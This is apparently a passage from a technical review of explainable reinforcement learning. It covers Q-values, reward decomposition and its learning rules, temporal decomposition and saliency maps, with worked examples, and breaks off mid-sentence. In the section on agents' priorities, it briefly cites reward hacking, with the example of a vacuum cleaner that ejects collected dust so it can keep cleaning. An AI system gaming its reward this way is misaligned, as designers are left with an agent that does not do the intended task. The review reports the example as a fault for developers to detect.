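# Explaining reinforcement learning agents: single decisions and whole policies

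## What does a reinforcement learning agent compute, and what is there to explain?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots, driving and medical treatment. Most current agents store what they learn as thousands or millions of numbers in neural networks, and nobody can read the reasons for an action from those numbers. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain why such an agent acts as it does, either at one moment or overall.

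### States, rewards and Q-values

The standard vocabulary comes from the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. In their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, at each time step and picks an action. One step later the environment returns a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may specify one action or give each action a probability.

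The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, and a discount factor, written γ and set between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is worth γ times its face value, the one after that γ², and so on. With γ at 0 only the next reward matters, and the closer γ comes to 1 the more farsighted the agent becomes. The value of taking action *a* in state *s* is then

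Q(s, a) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … ], starting in s, taking a, and following the policy from then on,

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the coming rewards and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. A trained agent holds only an estimate of this average. That estimate is its Q-value, and it is what explanation methods have to work with. The function that produces such estimates, nowadays usually a neural network, is the value function. Some value functions give one number for each action in a state, others a single number for the state as a whole.

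Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to play Pacman with a reward of 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and −10 for dying. Suppose γ is 0.9 and we ignore everything after the fourth step. If Pacman turns left, it eats a normal pill on each of the next three steps, for a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If it turns right, it crosses two empty squares and eats a power pill on the third step, which is worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, so turning right is better despite the delay. If a ghost near the power pill has a one-in-five chance of catching Pacman on the fourth step, the risk subtracts 0.2 × 0.729 × 10, or about 1.46. Turning right is then worth only 2.59, so turning left is better.

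Values depend on the policy as well as on the rewards. Sutton and Barto give the example of a five-by-five grid in which the agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving one special square and −1 for bumping into the edge. For a policy that moves at random, with γ = 0.9, the special square has a value of 8.8, which is less than 10 because leaving it takes the agent to the border of the grid, where random moves soon hit the edge. A Q-value is therefore a forecast about this particular agent, including the effects of its poor choices.

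### How the agent learns and chooses

A deep Q-network, or DQN, takes the state as input and outputs one Q-value for each action. After each step, the learning rule computes a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the new state, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards it. In the simplest version, which uses a table instead of a network, if the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best next value is 3 and γ is 0.9, the target is 3.7, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 2.17. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) combined this rule with a neural network that read the screen directly, and trained it on random samples from a memory of past steps. Septon and colleagues, like most later users of the method, also computed the target with a second copy of the network that they updated only at intervals, which keeps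 the target from shifting at every update. During training, the agent mostly takes the action with the highest Q-value but occasionally takes a random one, so that it keeps learning about the alternatives.

An actor-critic agent learns an actor and a critic together. The actor is the policy and gives a probability for each action, while the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current state. Training raises an action's probability when the action turns out better than the critic's estimate and lowers it when the action turns out worse. A DQN, by contrast, estimates the future reward for every action, including the ones it passes over, so a person can compare the estimates to see how close a decision was. A critic that scores only states doesn't allow this comparison, and the actor's probabilities show which action is likelier but not how much reward each is expected to bring.

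### Why an agent is harder to explain than an image classifier

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) point out in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning agents and classifiers share one source of opacity, a network that turns many input numbers into one output. Tools made for classifiers therefore carry over easily. For example, a saliency map, which shows which parts of the input most affect the network's output, works on a game screen much as it works on a photograph. Even a small network can be unreadable. One of the driving agents that Septon and colleagues trained takes in 25 numbers and passes them through two layers of 256 units, which means about 76,000 adjustable weights.

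An agent may act now for a reward that arrives many steps later, whereas a classifier's answer depends on the picture in front of it. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate this with a grid in which the agent must pick up a key and carry it to the lock of the same colour, and where crossing ice sometimes brings a large penalty. If the agent moves right, one correct explanation is that it picked up the blue key some time ago. Another is that the blue lock lies further in that direction, and a third is that the route over the ice is faster and the agent prioritises speed over safety. A map of the important squares in the current state would not fully convey any of these reasons.

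The agent's own actions also affect what it sees next. An image classifier's developers have a fixed set of labelled pictures, each independent of the others, and several explanation methods use that set. An agent has no natural equivalent, because a change in its policy changes which states it reaches and therefore which states are worth asking about. Someone who builds an artificial state to test the agent may be studying a situation that the agent would never reach.

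An action's value is a single number, so it doesn't show the gains and dangers that make it up. In the Pacman case above, turning right had a value of 2.59, which was a gain of 4.05 minus a danger of 1.46. A safer move with a smaller gain could have exactly the same value. The number also doesn't show when rewards are expected. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) describes a moment in the Atari game Seaquest when firing brings an expected reward at once and waiting brings it slightly later, with no long-term difference between the two.

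A designer who wrote the reward function may still not know what the agent will prioritize. Septon and colleagues found that a Pacman agent trained on the plain rewards concentrated on normal pills, the item with the lowest reward, because the maze holds so many of them. They had to watch each agent's actions and Q-values through several full games to establish what it prioritized. An agent can also earn reward in a way the designer did not intend, which is called reward hacking. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can go on cleaning.

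### One decision or the whole policy

A local explanation concerns one decision or value estimate in one state, while a global explanation concerns how the agent behaves across many states. Saliency maps are local, and so is reward decomposition, which splits the reward into named components and learns a separate Q-value for each. Global explanations include policy summaries, which are small sets of states or clips chosen to convey a policy.

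The distinction between explaining an action and explaining a policy is less clear than the definitions suggest. If a policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action, then the whole tree describes the policy and one path through it explains one action. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, classify such trees as explanations of single actions and call policy-level explanation the less-studied category. Saulières (2025), in a larger survey with the same main title, classifies them as explanations of the policy and counts 176 works at the policy level and 90 at the action level. Much of the apparent disagreement about where the field has put its effort comes from this difference in classification. Saulières also counts only 13 works that explain a particular sequence of actions, which falls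 between the two levels.

Four driving agents from Septon and colleagues' study make it easy to see what each level leaves out. All four steer a car along a multi-lane highway, and all receive −3 for a crash, which ends the run. They differ in what earns them reward:

| Agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Being in the right-most lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
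| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Suppose a short clip shows the car moving from the middle of the road into the right-most lane. Good Citizen and Basic would make this move to be in that lane, while Dazed and Confused might make it just to change lanes. A viewer can't tell from the clip which reward was behind the move. The Q-values of each action just before the move, split by type of reward, provide evidence about this. If the lane-changing component is by far the largest, the agent is probably Dazed and Confused. But these Q-values cover only one traffic situation. They don't show whether the car keeps weaving when the road is crowded, or what it does behind a slow vehicle once it is already on the right.

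The main argument for giving people both levels together is that the clips show the range of behaviour and the split values show what the agent expects from it. A more practical argument is that a local explanation always belongs to some state, so somebody has to decide which states to show. Septon and colleagues ran each trained driving agent 2,000 times to collect material. At 80 steps a run, the maximum length in training, that makes 160,000 decisions, and their participants saw eight. A method that picks out informative states for a policy summary can pick them for the local explanations too. However, the combination has a drawback. Because the bars for the split values change from state to state, the researchers replaced the usual video clips with still images, so viewers of the combined version did not see the moments before and after each decision.

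### Built in or added after training

A second distinction, independent of the first, is between intrinsic explanations, which are part of the agent's design, and post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces once the agent is finished. A policy learned directly as a decision tree is intrinsic. Septon and colleagues also classify reward decomposition as intrinsic, because the agent learns a value for each reward component during training and adds these values up to choose its action. Its network is still as opaque as any other, but the values shown in the explanation are the ones the agent uses to choose.

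Explanations computed after training work on agents that already exist, but they may not be faithful, meaning that they may not accurately reflect what drives the agent's behaviour. One common approach trains a decision tree to imitate the network and then explains the tree. In *Why?* (2021) the trees agreed with the original policy at least 99 per cent of the time, but the researchers had deliberately fitted them very tightly to the domains they studied. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a Mario game in which deeper trees scored better but were harder to follow, and still performed worse than the network. Milani and colleagues note that even when the imitation is close, the explanation describes the imitation rather than the original network. They worry most about systems that learn from human-written examples to put an agent's actions into words, because such a system can produce a plausible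 account that is unrelated to how the agent decided, and people would then have no good reason to trust it.

### Who wants to know

Developers want to find faults before the agent goes into use. They ask whether it relies on an accidental feature of its training environment, whether small disturbances disrupt its behavior, and whether it has found a way to earn reward without doing the intended task. They can follow technical explanations and so far have been the main readers of them. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study of machine learning in general, found that local explanations were used mainly by engineers and data scientists, who audited models with them before release, and that end users rarely saw them.

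Operators work alongside a system and have to decide, case by case, whether to follow it, as a doctor does with a treatment recommendation. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) studied staff who would work with rule-based learning systems. It found that operators use explanations to check whether a decision is plausible against their own mental model, meaning their understanding of how things work and what will happen next. Less experienced operators also use explanations to correct that model. Operators wanted short texts about the case at hand, and many did not care about explanations as long as the output was right.

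Laypeople, such as the passenger in a self-driving car, need to know in everyday terms what the agent will do and whether to rely on it. Gajcin and Dusparic add that people often understand an event best by comparing it with a similar one that ended differently, and that people affected by a decision want to know what they could change. *Why? Why not? When?* lists three typical questions in its title. The first two can concern a single decision. Answering "when" requires looking across many states to find the conditions under which the agent takes an action.

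Laypeople and operators have had little influence on the research. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) observed that developers, theorists and ethicists write nearly all of the literature on explanation, and that users, including operators, generally do not contribute. Of the 238 works that Saulières places squarely within explainable reinforcement learning, 55 include a user study of their method.

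## How can the agent's value estimate at one step be broken into readable parts?

Designers usually build a reward from several parts, such as points for pills and a penalty for dying, but give the agent only the total. In reward decomposition, the agent receives the parts separately and learns a Q-value for each, so in the Pacman example a person could see the gain from the power pill and the danger from the ghost separately. Two newer methods split the Q-value by time to show when the agent expects its rewards.

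### Why the parts add up

Suppose the reward at each step is a sum of components, and write R_c,1, R_c,2 and so on for the coming rewards of component c. The component's Q-value is the average discounted sum of those rewards alone:

Q_c(s, a) = E[ R_c,1 + γR_c,2 + γ²R_c,3 + … ], starting in s, taking a, and following the policy from then on.

The full Q-value is the same average for the total reward. Replacing each reward by the sum of its components, and grouping the terms by component, gives

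Q(s, a) = E[ Σ_c (R_c,1 + γR_c,2 + γ²R_c,3 + …) ] = Σ_c E[ R_c,1 + γR_c,2 + γ²R_c,3 + … ] = Σ_c Q_c(s, a),

where Σ_c is the sum over all components. The middle step uses the linearity of expectation, which means that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. This holds even when the components affect each other, as they do in Pacman, where a dead agent eats no more pills.

The total reward must be a sum of components, but each component can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the state. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) also gives each component a weight. The weights stay outside the component Q-values, so a designer can calculate what the current policy would be worth under different weights without any new training. The derivation also requires every component's average to be taken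 under the same policy, which is easier to overlook. One influential learning method breaks this condition, so its component values mean something different.

### From faster learning to explanation

Reward decomposition began as a way to build agents. In 2003, Russell and Zimdars, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a complex agent from simpler subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. The subagents send their Q-values for every action to a central arbitrator, which adds them up for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. In some cases, a subagent can work with a much smaller set of states and actions than the whole task requires.

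In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) used the idea to make deep networks learn faster. Their network has several heads that share its lower layers, and each head outputs the Q-values for one reward component. The agent uses the sum of these values to choose its actions. A component usually depends on only a few features of the state, so its values should be easier to learn than the total. In one test, an agent had to collect five fruits placed at random among ten locations on a ten-by-ten grid, and the network had a head for each location. This agent did clearly better than a DQN with the same network. The architecture also scored above human level on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man.

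A year later, Erwig, Fern and colleagues were the first to use reward decomposition for explanation, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. They studied programs in which the programmer leaves some choices to reinforcement learning. The programmer labels each reward with a type, and the program learns a Q-value for each type. Their example is a grid with eight fruits, where lightning strikes some places more often than others and a strike ends the game. Ordinary Q-values show that moving right is best in a certain state, but they don't show which fruit the agent is heading for or whether it is avoiding lightning. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues extended the approach to reinforcement learning agents in general in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, and examined which learning rules produce reliable component values.

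Researchers usually display these values as reward bars, a bar chart of the component Q-values for one or more actions. In the highway study by Septon and colleagues, the chart covered all five of the car's possible actions, whereas their Pacman chart covered only the action with the highest Q-value. Showing every action is safer, because a tall bar doesn't by itself explain a choice. Suppose the component for being in the right-most lane is worth 40 whether the car speeds up or slows down, while the speed component is worth 6 for speeding up and 2 for slowing down. The lane bar is far taller, but only the speed component differs between the two actions. Someone who saw only the bars for speeding up would probably think the lane was the reason for the choice. MacGlashan and colleagues devised an influence measure that accounts for this.

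### Comparing two actions

A reward difference explanation compares the chosen action with an alternative, one component at a time. For actions a₁ and a₂ in state s, the difference for component c is

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

A positive difference is a reason for choosing a₁, and a negative one is a reason against it. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm to pick up objects of a certain shape in a set order of colours. In one scene the robot chose a blue cube, which scored 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, over a red cube, which scored 0.017 for colour and 0.745 for shape. The differences are +0.540 for colour and −0.229 for shape, so the robot chose the blue cube for its colour even though the red one scored better on shape.

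Lu and colleagues also passed such numbers to a language model, which used plain sentences to answer questions about the choice. This makes the explanation easier to read, but the answers depend on the numbers in the prompt. In their published example, the prompt lists a shape difference of −0.09 between the chosen cube and another blue one, but the component values beside it give +0.09.

With eight or ten components, even a chart of differences is hard to take in. Erwig and colleagues therefore introduced the minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons needed to justify the preference. Juozapaitis and colleagues refined it into two sets, one of reasons for the action and one of reasons against it. The calculation has four steps:

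1. Add up the sizes of all the negative differences. This is the total disadvantage, d = Σ |Δ_c| over the components where Δ_c < 0.
2. Find the smallest set of positive differences whose sum is greater than d. This set is MSX⁺. If several sets are equally small, take the one with the largest sum.
3. Add up MSX⁺ without its smallest member. Call the result v.
4. Find the smallest set of negative differences whose total size is greater than v. This set is MSX⁻.

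Suppose a driving agent prefers overtaking a lorry to staying behind it. Overtaking is better by 4 for speed, 3 for arriving on time and 1 for a clear view, but worse by 5 for the risk of a crash, so its net advantage is 4 + 3 + 1 − 5 = 3. The total disadvantage d is 5. Speed alone gives 4 and speed with the view gives 5, neither of which exceeds d. Speed and punctuality give 7, so they form MSX⁺, and the explanation leaves out the view. Removing punctuality, the smaller of the two, leaves 4, so v is 4. The crash risk of 5 is greater than v, so it forms MSX⁻. A short explanation would be that the agent overtakes because the gains in speed and punctuality outweigh the added risk of a crash.

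MSX⁻ shows why every reason in MSX⁺ is necessary. If either speed or punctuality were missing, the crash risk would outweigh the other. MSX⁻ can also shorten the list of disadvantages. If the total disadvantage of 5 consisted of 4.5 for crash risk and 0.5 for fuel, d and v would stay the same, and crash risk alone would still exceed 4, so the explanation would omit fuel. When every difference favours the chosen action, there are no disadvantages to outweigh, and Juozapaitis and colleagues treat both sets as empty.

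How much this shortens an explanation depends on the task. In the lightning grid, moving right was better than moving up because three fruits contributed 0.22, which outweighed disadvantages of 0.20 spread over four reward types. Moving right was better than moving left because a single fruit contributed 0.14, which outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. When Erwig and colleagues counted how many reward types each explanation needed, over all pairs of actions for an optimal policy, one was enough in the vast majority of cases. But the grid is simple and most of its reward types are fruits of equal value, so other tasks may need longer explanations.

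Juozapaitis and colleagues found a less expected pattern in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it safely. The reward includes shaping rewards, extra rewards that guide learning, such as one for getting closer to the landing pad. Close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should matter most, the minimal sufficient explanation consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for speed and for distance to the pad. The rewards for the task itself hardly affected the decision. The same was generally true at other points in the descent.

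### Why the learning rule matters

All these explanations rely on the component Q-values being correct, which depends on how the agent learns them. An example shows what can go wrong. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and rewards are not discounted. Going left leads to a fork where it can collect either 10 of reward A or 10 of reward B, but not both. Going right gives 6 of A and 6 of B. Going right is best, because it gives a total of 12 rather than 10.

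The Hybrid Reward Architecture updates each head separately. After a step that brings reward r_c and leads to state s′, the target for component c is

r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. Each head takes the maximum over its own values. Its target therefore assumes that from the next step on the agent will act for that component alone. For head A, going left is worth 10, because the agent could turn towards A at the fork. For head B it is also worth 10, because the agent could turn towards B. The sum is 20, so the agent goes left, collects 10 and misses the 12 on the right.

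The alternative is to find the next action first, using all the components together. Let a⁺ be the action with the highest summed Q-value in s′. The target for every component is then

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺).

At the fork, the agent now has to choose one branch before either component can include it. The two branches tie, so suppose the agent turns towards A.

| Learning rule and action | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Sum | Reward the agent would get |
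|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heads, left | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Separate heads, right | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| One shared policy, left | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| One shared policy, right | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of a sum, and the two are equal only if a single action is best for every component. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show that separate heads therefore overestimate the value of states where different actions are best for different components. In their simplest example, two goals are one step away, reaching either one ends the run, and the agent can also stay where it is. If each goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, going to a goal has a value of 1. Staying has a value of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because each head's value is calculated as if the agent will go to that head's goal next. The agent therefore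 always stays where it is and never reaches either goal.

Laroche and colleagues saw the same thing in a maze game with fruits and ghosts. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close. With γ at 0.4, it played almost perfectly, because distant fruits counted for so little that it went to the nearest one. A low discount factor can hide the flaw, but it also makes the agent short-sighted. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, agents with a low discount factor could no longer detect distant fruits reliably.

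This flaw was already known in 2003, when Russell and Zimdars reported that separate Q-learning by each subagent leads to suboptimal behaviour overall. They used Sarsa instead, a learning rule whose target is based on the action the agent actually takes next, and with it the whole agent reaches an optimal policy. Van Seijen and colleagues also acknowledged that their summed target generally does not lead to the best policy, but they accepted this because they wanted values that a network could learn quickly. That trade-off can be a good one for building a strong Pac-Man player, but it is a poor one for reading the heads as an explanation.

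Juozapaitis and colleagues measured how poor it can be in Cliffworld, a grid with cliffs, gold bars, a monster and treasure. The grid is small enough to compute the true component values of any policy exactly. The values learned with the shared-policy rule were almost identical to the true ones, while those of the Hybrid Reward Architecture were far off. The Hybrid Reward Architecture agent also failed at the task. In the cell directly below the treasure, it kept trying to move right, into a wall, until the run ended. Its component values show why. Taking the treasure ends the run, so the gold component was higher for every action that left time to fetch the gold, while the treasure component was calculated as if the agent could still take the treasure afterwards. The cell works like the fork, with gold and treasure in place of A and B.

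Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, under the shared-policy rule, the total and each component converge to the correct values for the optimal policy if the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. Laroche and colleagues had earlier described essentially the same rule and shown that its summed values are those of the optimal policy, provided every component has access to the full state. The proof for each component matters more for explanation, because a correct total can still have wrong parts. There is no such guarantee for neural networks, and the evidence for them is experimental.

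Sarsa also evaluates all components under one policy, but during training that policy includes the random actions the agent takes to explore. Near a cliff, for example, the danger component includes the chance of a random step over the edge, even if the finished agent never moves at random. Reducing the randomness doesn't solve this, because comparing two actions requires value estimates for both, and the agent has to try inferior actions often enough to estimate their values.

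Van Seijen and colleagues also tried a target in which every head estimates what would happen if the agent moved at random from the next step on. All heads then refer to the same policy, so the components add up exactly, and this version did best in the fruit task. However, the bars would show forecasts for random movement, which would exaggerate the risk in dangerous places. Laroche and colleagues found that an agent trained this way struggled to collect the last fruits because it avoided distant ghosts.

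The problem need not arise in actor-critic agents, because the critic evaluates the actor's current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues give the critic one output for each reward component, update each output with its own reward, and sum the outputs when they improve the actor. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) also gives each reward component its own branch of the value network, though the purpose is to train robots more efficiently.

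### What it means for reward bars to be faithful

Septon and colleagues call reward decomposition faithful in the sense that the agent uses the same numbers to choose its actions. But a viewer will probably also read each bar as a forecast of what the agent will receive. In the fork example, the bars from separate heads show why the agent chooses left, but they are wrong as forecasts. The 10 for A and the 10 for B cause the agent to go left, but it never receives both. With one shared policy, the agent still chooses using the numbers in the bars, and these are also correct forecasts once training has converged.

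Even then, a near tie can make the bars misleading. At the fork, the shared-policy agent might equally turn towards B, and the bars for going left would then be 0 and 10. The total would be the same, but a viewer could conclude from either chart that only one of the rewards affects the agent's choices.

Septon and colleagues updated each head individually, so their bars came from the separate-heads rule. They checked that their highway agent learned about as well as one without decomposition, but this is little evidence that the bars are accurate, since the components can be wrong even when the policy performs well. The lane-changing head's values are computed as if the car will later change lanes whenever that earns reward, and the right-lane head's values as if it will stay on the right, although the car can't do both. The order of the bars may still reflect the agent's priorities, which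 the participants had to judge, and the bars did help them. This doesn't show whether people could use the same bars to predict the rewards the agent would collect.

The components can also help developers check training. In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed large positive Q-values for components that could only bring penalties, such as the one for high speed. They traced the error to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, which produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. A positive total would have looked normal, because the total also includes real rewards. This happened in the agent with separate heads, so even bars that forecast poorly can help a developer find a fault.

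### Splitting the value by time

Reward components show what the agent expects but not when. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* illustrates this with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down along a row of four coins worth 1 point each. With γ at 0.95, flying up has a Q-value of 3.26 and flying down 3.52. The small gap might suggest that the two routes are much alike. Split by time step, the values are:

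| Route | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later | 4 steps later | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes bring 4 points in total. The drone prefers the coins only because most of them arrive sooner and so are discounted less.

The method, temporal reward decomposition, replaces the single output for each action with a list of N + 1 numbers, one for each of the next N steps and one for everything after that. To learn the list, the agent takes the list for its best action in the next state, multiplies it by γ and moves every entry one place later. It then puts the reward it has just received in the first place and adds the last two entries together. For example, when the drone is next to the first coin, its list begins 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86. Multiplying these numbers by 0.95 and moving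 them one place gives the 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 in the table. The best next action is the one with the highest sum over the whole list, so all the entries refer to the same policy, which avoids the flaw of the separate heads.

An ordinary Q-value can't be split into such a list, because many different lists have the same sum. Explaining an existing agent this way therefore requires more training. The researchers started from finished DQN agents for three Atari games and trained new agents to imitate them while learning to output the list. In Breakout the new agent scored 399 against the original's 387, and in Space Invaders 1,444 against 1,324. Training ran only about 10 per cent slower. However, the explanation describes the new agent, whose Q-values are close but not identical to the original's.

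Looking 40 steps ahead, the Space Invaders agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits a game in which it can fire only at intervals. Its predictions were confident for the first two rewards but spread over several steps for the later ones. Training had limited every reward in these games to 0 or 1, so an expected reward of 0.8 at some step also means an 80 per cent chance of scoring then. If rewards varied in size, 0.8 could instead mean a small chance of a large reward. For longer periods, one entry can cover several steps, which keeps the list short but makes the timing less precise.

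Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, leave the agent as it is and train separate predictors, called explainers, to forecast what will happen under its policy. The forecast can be of a reward or an event, such as a taxi picking up its passenger. For an event, the explainer predicts the probability that it happens exactly h steps from now. It learns cumulative values, which cover everything up to a given step, and then subtracts neighbouring ones. If, without discounting, the expected number of pickups is 0.65 up to step 4 and 0.95 up to step 5, then the probability of a pickup at step 5 is 0.30. The explainers also learn about actions the policy would not choose, so a person can compare what is expected to happen after two different actions.

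The test used a simulated taxi that must pick up and deliver a passenger before it runs out of fuel. One move in ten fails because of traffic but still burns fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed a pickup around steps 4 to 5 and a drop-off around steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, it showed refuelling between steps 4 and 12, a pickup from about step 18 and a drop-off after step 23. The policy had thus learned a refuelling threshold between 9 and 10 units, which a single pair of Q-values would not have shown. The forecast for 10 units also included a small chance of refuelling, for runs in which the taxi met traffic early.

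The simulation was simple enough to calculate the true probabilities, and the average squared error was below 0.001 for every event. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable, but the largest errors are a reason for more caution. Depending on the event, the largest error was between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the policy would choose, and between about 0.2 and almost 0.8 for other actions. Explaining why the taxi did not take a different route requires the forecasts for those other actions, and a few of them were badly wrong even in this small simulation.

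Unlike the outputs of the separate heads, the explainers' forecasts can be accurate but play no part in how the agent chooses its actions. They show what is likely to happen after a decision, and a person has to infer from this why the agent made it.

The two kinds of decomposition can be combined. If the reward is a sum of components, each component has its own expected value at each future step, and Ruggeri and colleagues derive a formula for these values. In the taxi example, the combined chart shows the pickup, the drop-off and the possible penalty for an empty tank as separate amounts at separate times. But a chart of 6 components over 30 steps contains 180 numbers for each action. Neither of the papers on decomposition over time tested its charts with users.

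### When there are no readable parts to show

A reward can be split in infinitely many ways, and the split that helps an agent learn may not help a person understand it. Van Seijen and colleagues chose components that each depend on few features of the state, which gave them one component for each fruit location. A bar labelled "fruit at location 7" would be accurate, but a user would learn little from it about the agent's strategy. Small components could also be invisible on a chart that fits the largest one. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the rewards in Ms. Pac-Man differ by three orders of magnitude.

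Some rewards have no natural parts. Lu and colleagues say that most robot tasks use a single reward for success or failure, so they defined new components from properties that people recognise, such as colour and shape. They also replaced small movements with whole actions, such as grasping the object at a certain point, because a set of bars for "move left" can't show which object the robot is heading for when several lie to the left of the gripper.

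An agent can also learn the split itself. In *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) gave a network two or three unnamed channels whose predicted rewards had to add up to the total, and trained it so that different channels would favour different actions. They then inspected a two-channel agent trained on Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots sharks and rescues divers. One channel was dominant when the submarine surfaced to deliver divers and take in oxygen, and the other when it shot sharks. This split is readable, but the researchers already knew the game's sources of reward and could look for them. They also chose the number of channels, and the first channel combines rescue with survival, which a designer might have wanted to keep apart. In a task with unfamiliar or overlapping goals, people may find no sensible name for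 a channel.

All of these methods need an estimate of future reward, which some agents don't have. Many language models now learn through methods that generate several answers to the same prompt, score them, and make the better-scoring answers more likely. This training uses the group's average score as its baseline and has no value function, so there is no Q-value to split. Someone could still train a separate predictor for such a model, as Ruggeri and colleagues did for the taxi. Its forecasts would describe the model's likely behaviour, but the model would not have used them.

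## Which features of a state change the agent's estimate?

Reward bars show the components of an estimate but not which features of the state produced it. If the danger bar is large in Pacman, a viewer can't tell which ghost is responsible. Researchers use saliency maps and counterfactuals to connect estimates to the input. A counterfactual is a changed state, such as one without the nearest ghost, for which the agent calculates a new estimate or chooses an action again.

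### Hiding part of the screen

The simplest way to find out whether a region of the screen matters is to hide it and see what happens to the output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this for actor-critic agents in four steps:

1. Run the network on the original screen and record its output.
2. Blur a small region around one point, leave the rest sharp, and run the network again.
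3. Score the point by how much the output changed.
4. Repeat this for points all over the screen and display the scores as a coloured overlay.

For the critic's estimate V, the score of point (i, j) is

S(i, j) = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²,

where I is the original screen and I′ is the screen blurred around (i, j). The actor's score is half the sum of the squared changes in its outputs for all the actions. The researchers used screens of 80 by 80 pixels and tested every fifth pixel in each direction, so one map needs 256 extra runs of the network. They chose blurring because a grey or black patch removes information but also adds edges and colours to which the network may react.

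An older method, occlusion sensitivity, covers a square of the state s with a solid colour to produce s′, then measures the drop in the Q-value of the chosen action, Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a). Suppose Pacman's Q-value for turning left is 10. Covering a pill lowers it to 7, and covering a ghost raises it to 13. The differences are +3 for the pill and −3 for the ghost, so the map shows that the pill raised the estimate and the ghost lowered it. A score that used half the squared difference would be 4.5 for both and would not show the direction of the effect.

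A Q-value also reflects both how good the situation is and how much better this action is than the others. If covering the displayed score lowers every action's Q-value by 2, the map will highlight the score even though the agent's choice stays the same. *Explain Your Move* (2019) introduced SARFA to address this. SARFA rates a region highly only if hiding it affects the chosen action in particular, and it discounts regions that mainly affect the other actions.

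Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five such methods on 1,000 states from each of four games. They started with a fully obscured screen, uncovered pixels in the map's order of importance, and measured how quickly the output for the chosen action recovered. Occlusion sensitivity was best at finding what drove the Q-value as a whole, while SARFA was best at finding what distinguished the chosen action from the others. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined highlighted the displayed score, but maps from all the other methods regularly did.

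The results also depended on how the pixels were hidden. In Pacman, maps made with black squares scored 3.08 when the test also hid pixels in black. When the test used random noise instead, they scored 0.54, which was worse than the 0.85 for maps with random scores. Maps made with grey squares scored well (2.98) when the test used noise, but were about as bad as random maps when it used black. A perturbation map therefore shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of damage to the picture, and a different kind may give a different map.

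### Following the estimate back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the Q-value of the chosen action backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. It requires no changes to the screen, but it needs access to the network's weights and activations, whereas perturbation needs only inputs and outputs.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, explain the procedure for a DQN. Let a_j be the activity of neuron j and w_jk the weight of its connection to neuron k in the next layer, so that a_j w_jk is what j contributes to k. Under the standard z⁺ rule, each neuron k passes its relevance R_k back to its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions:

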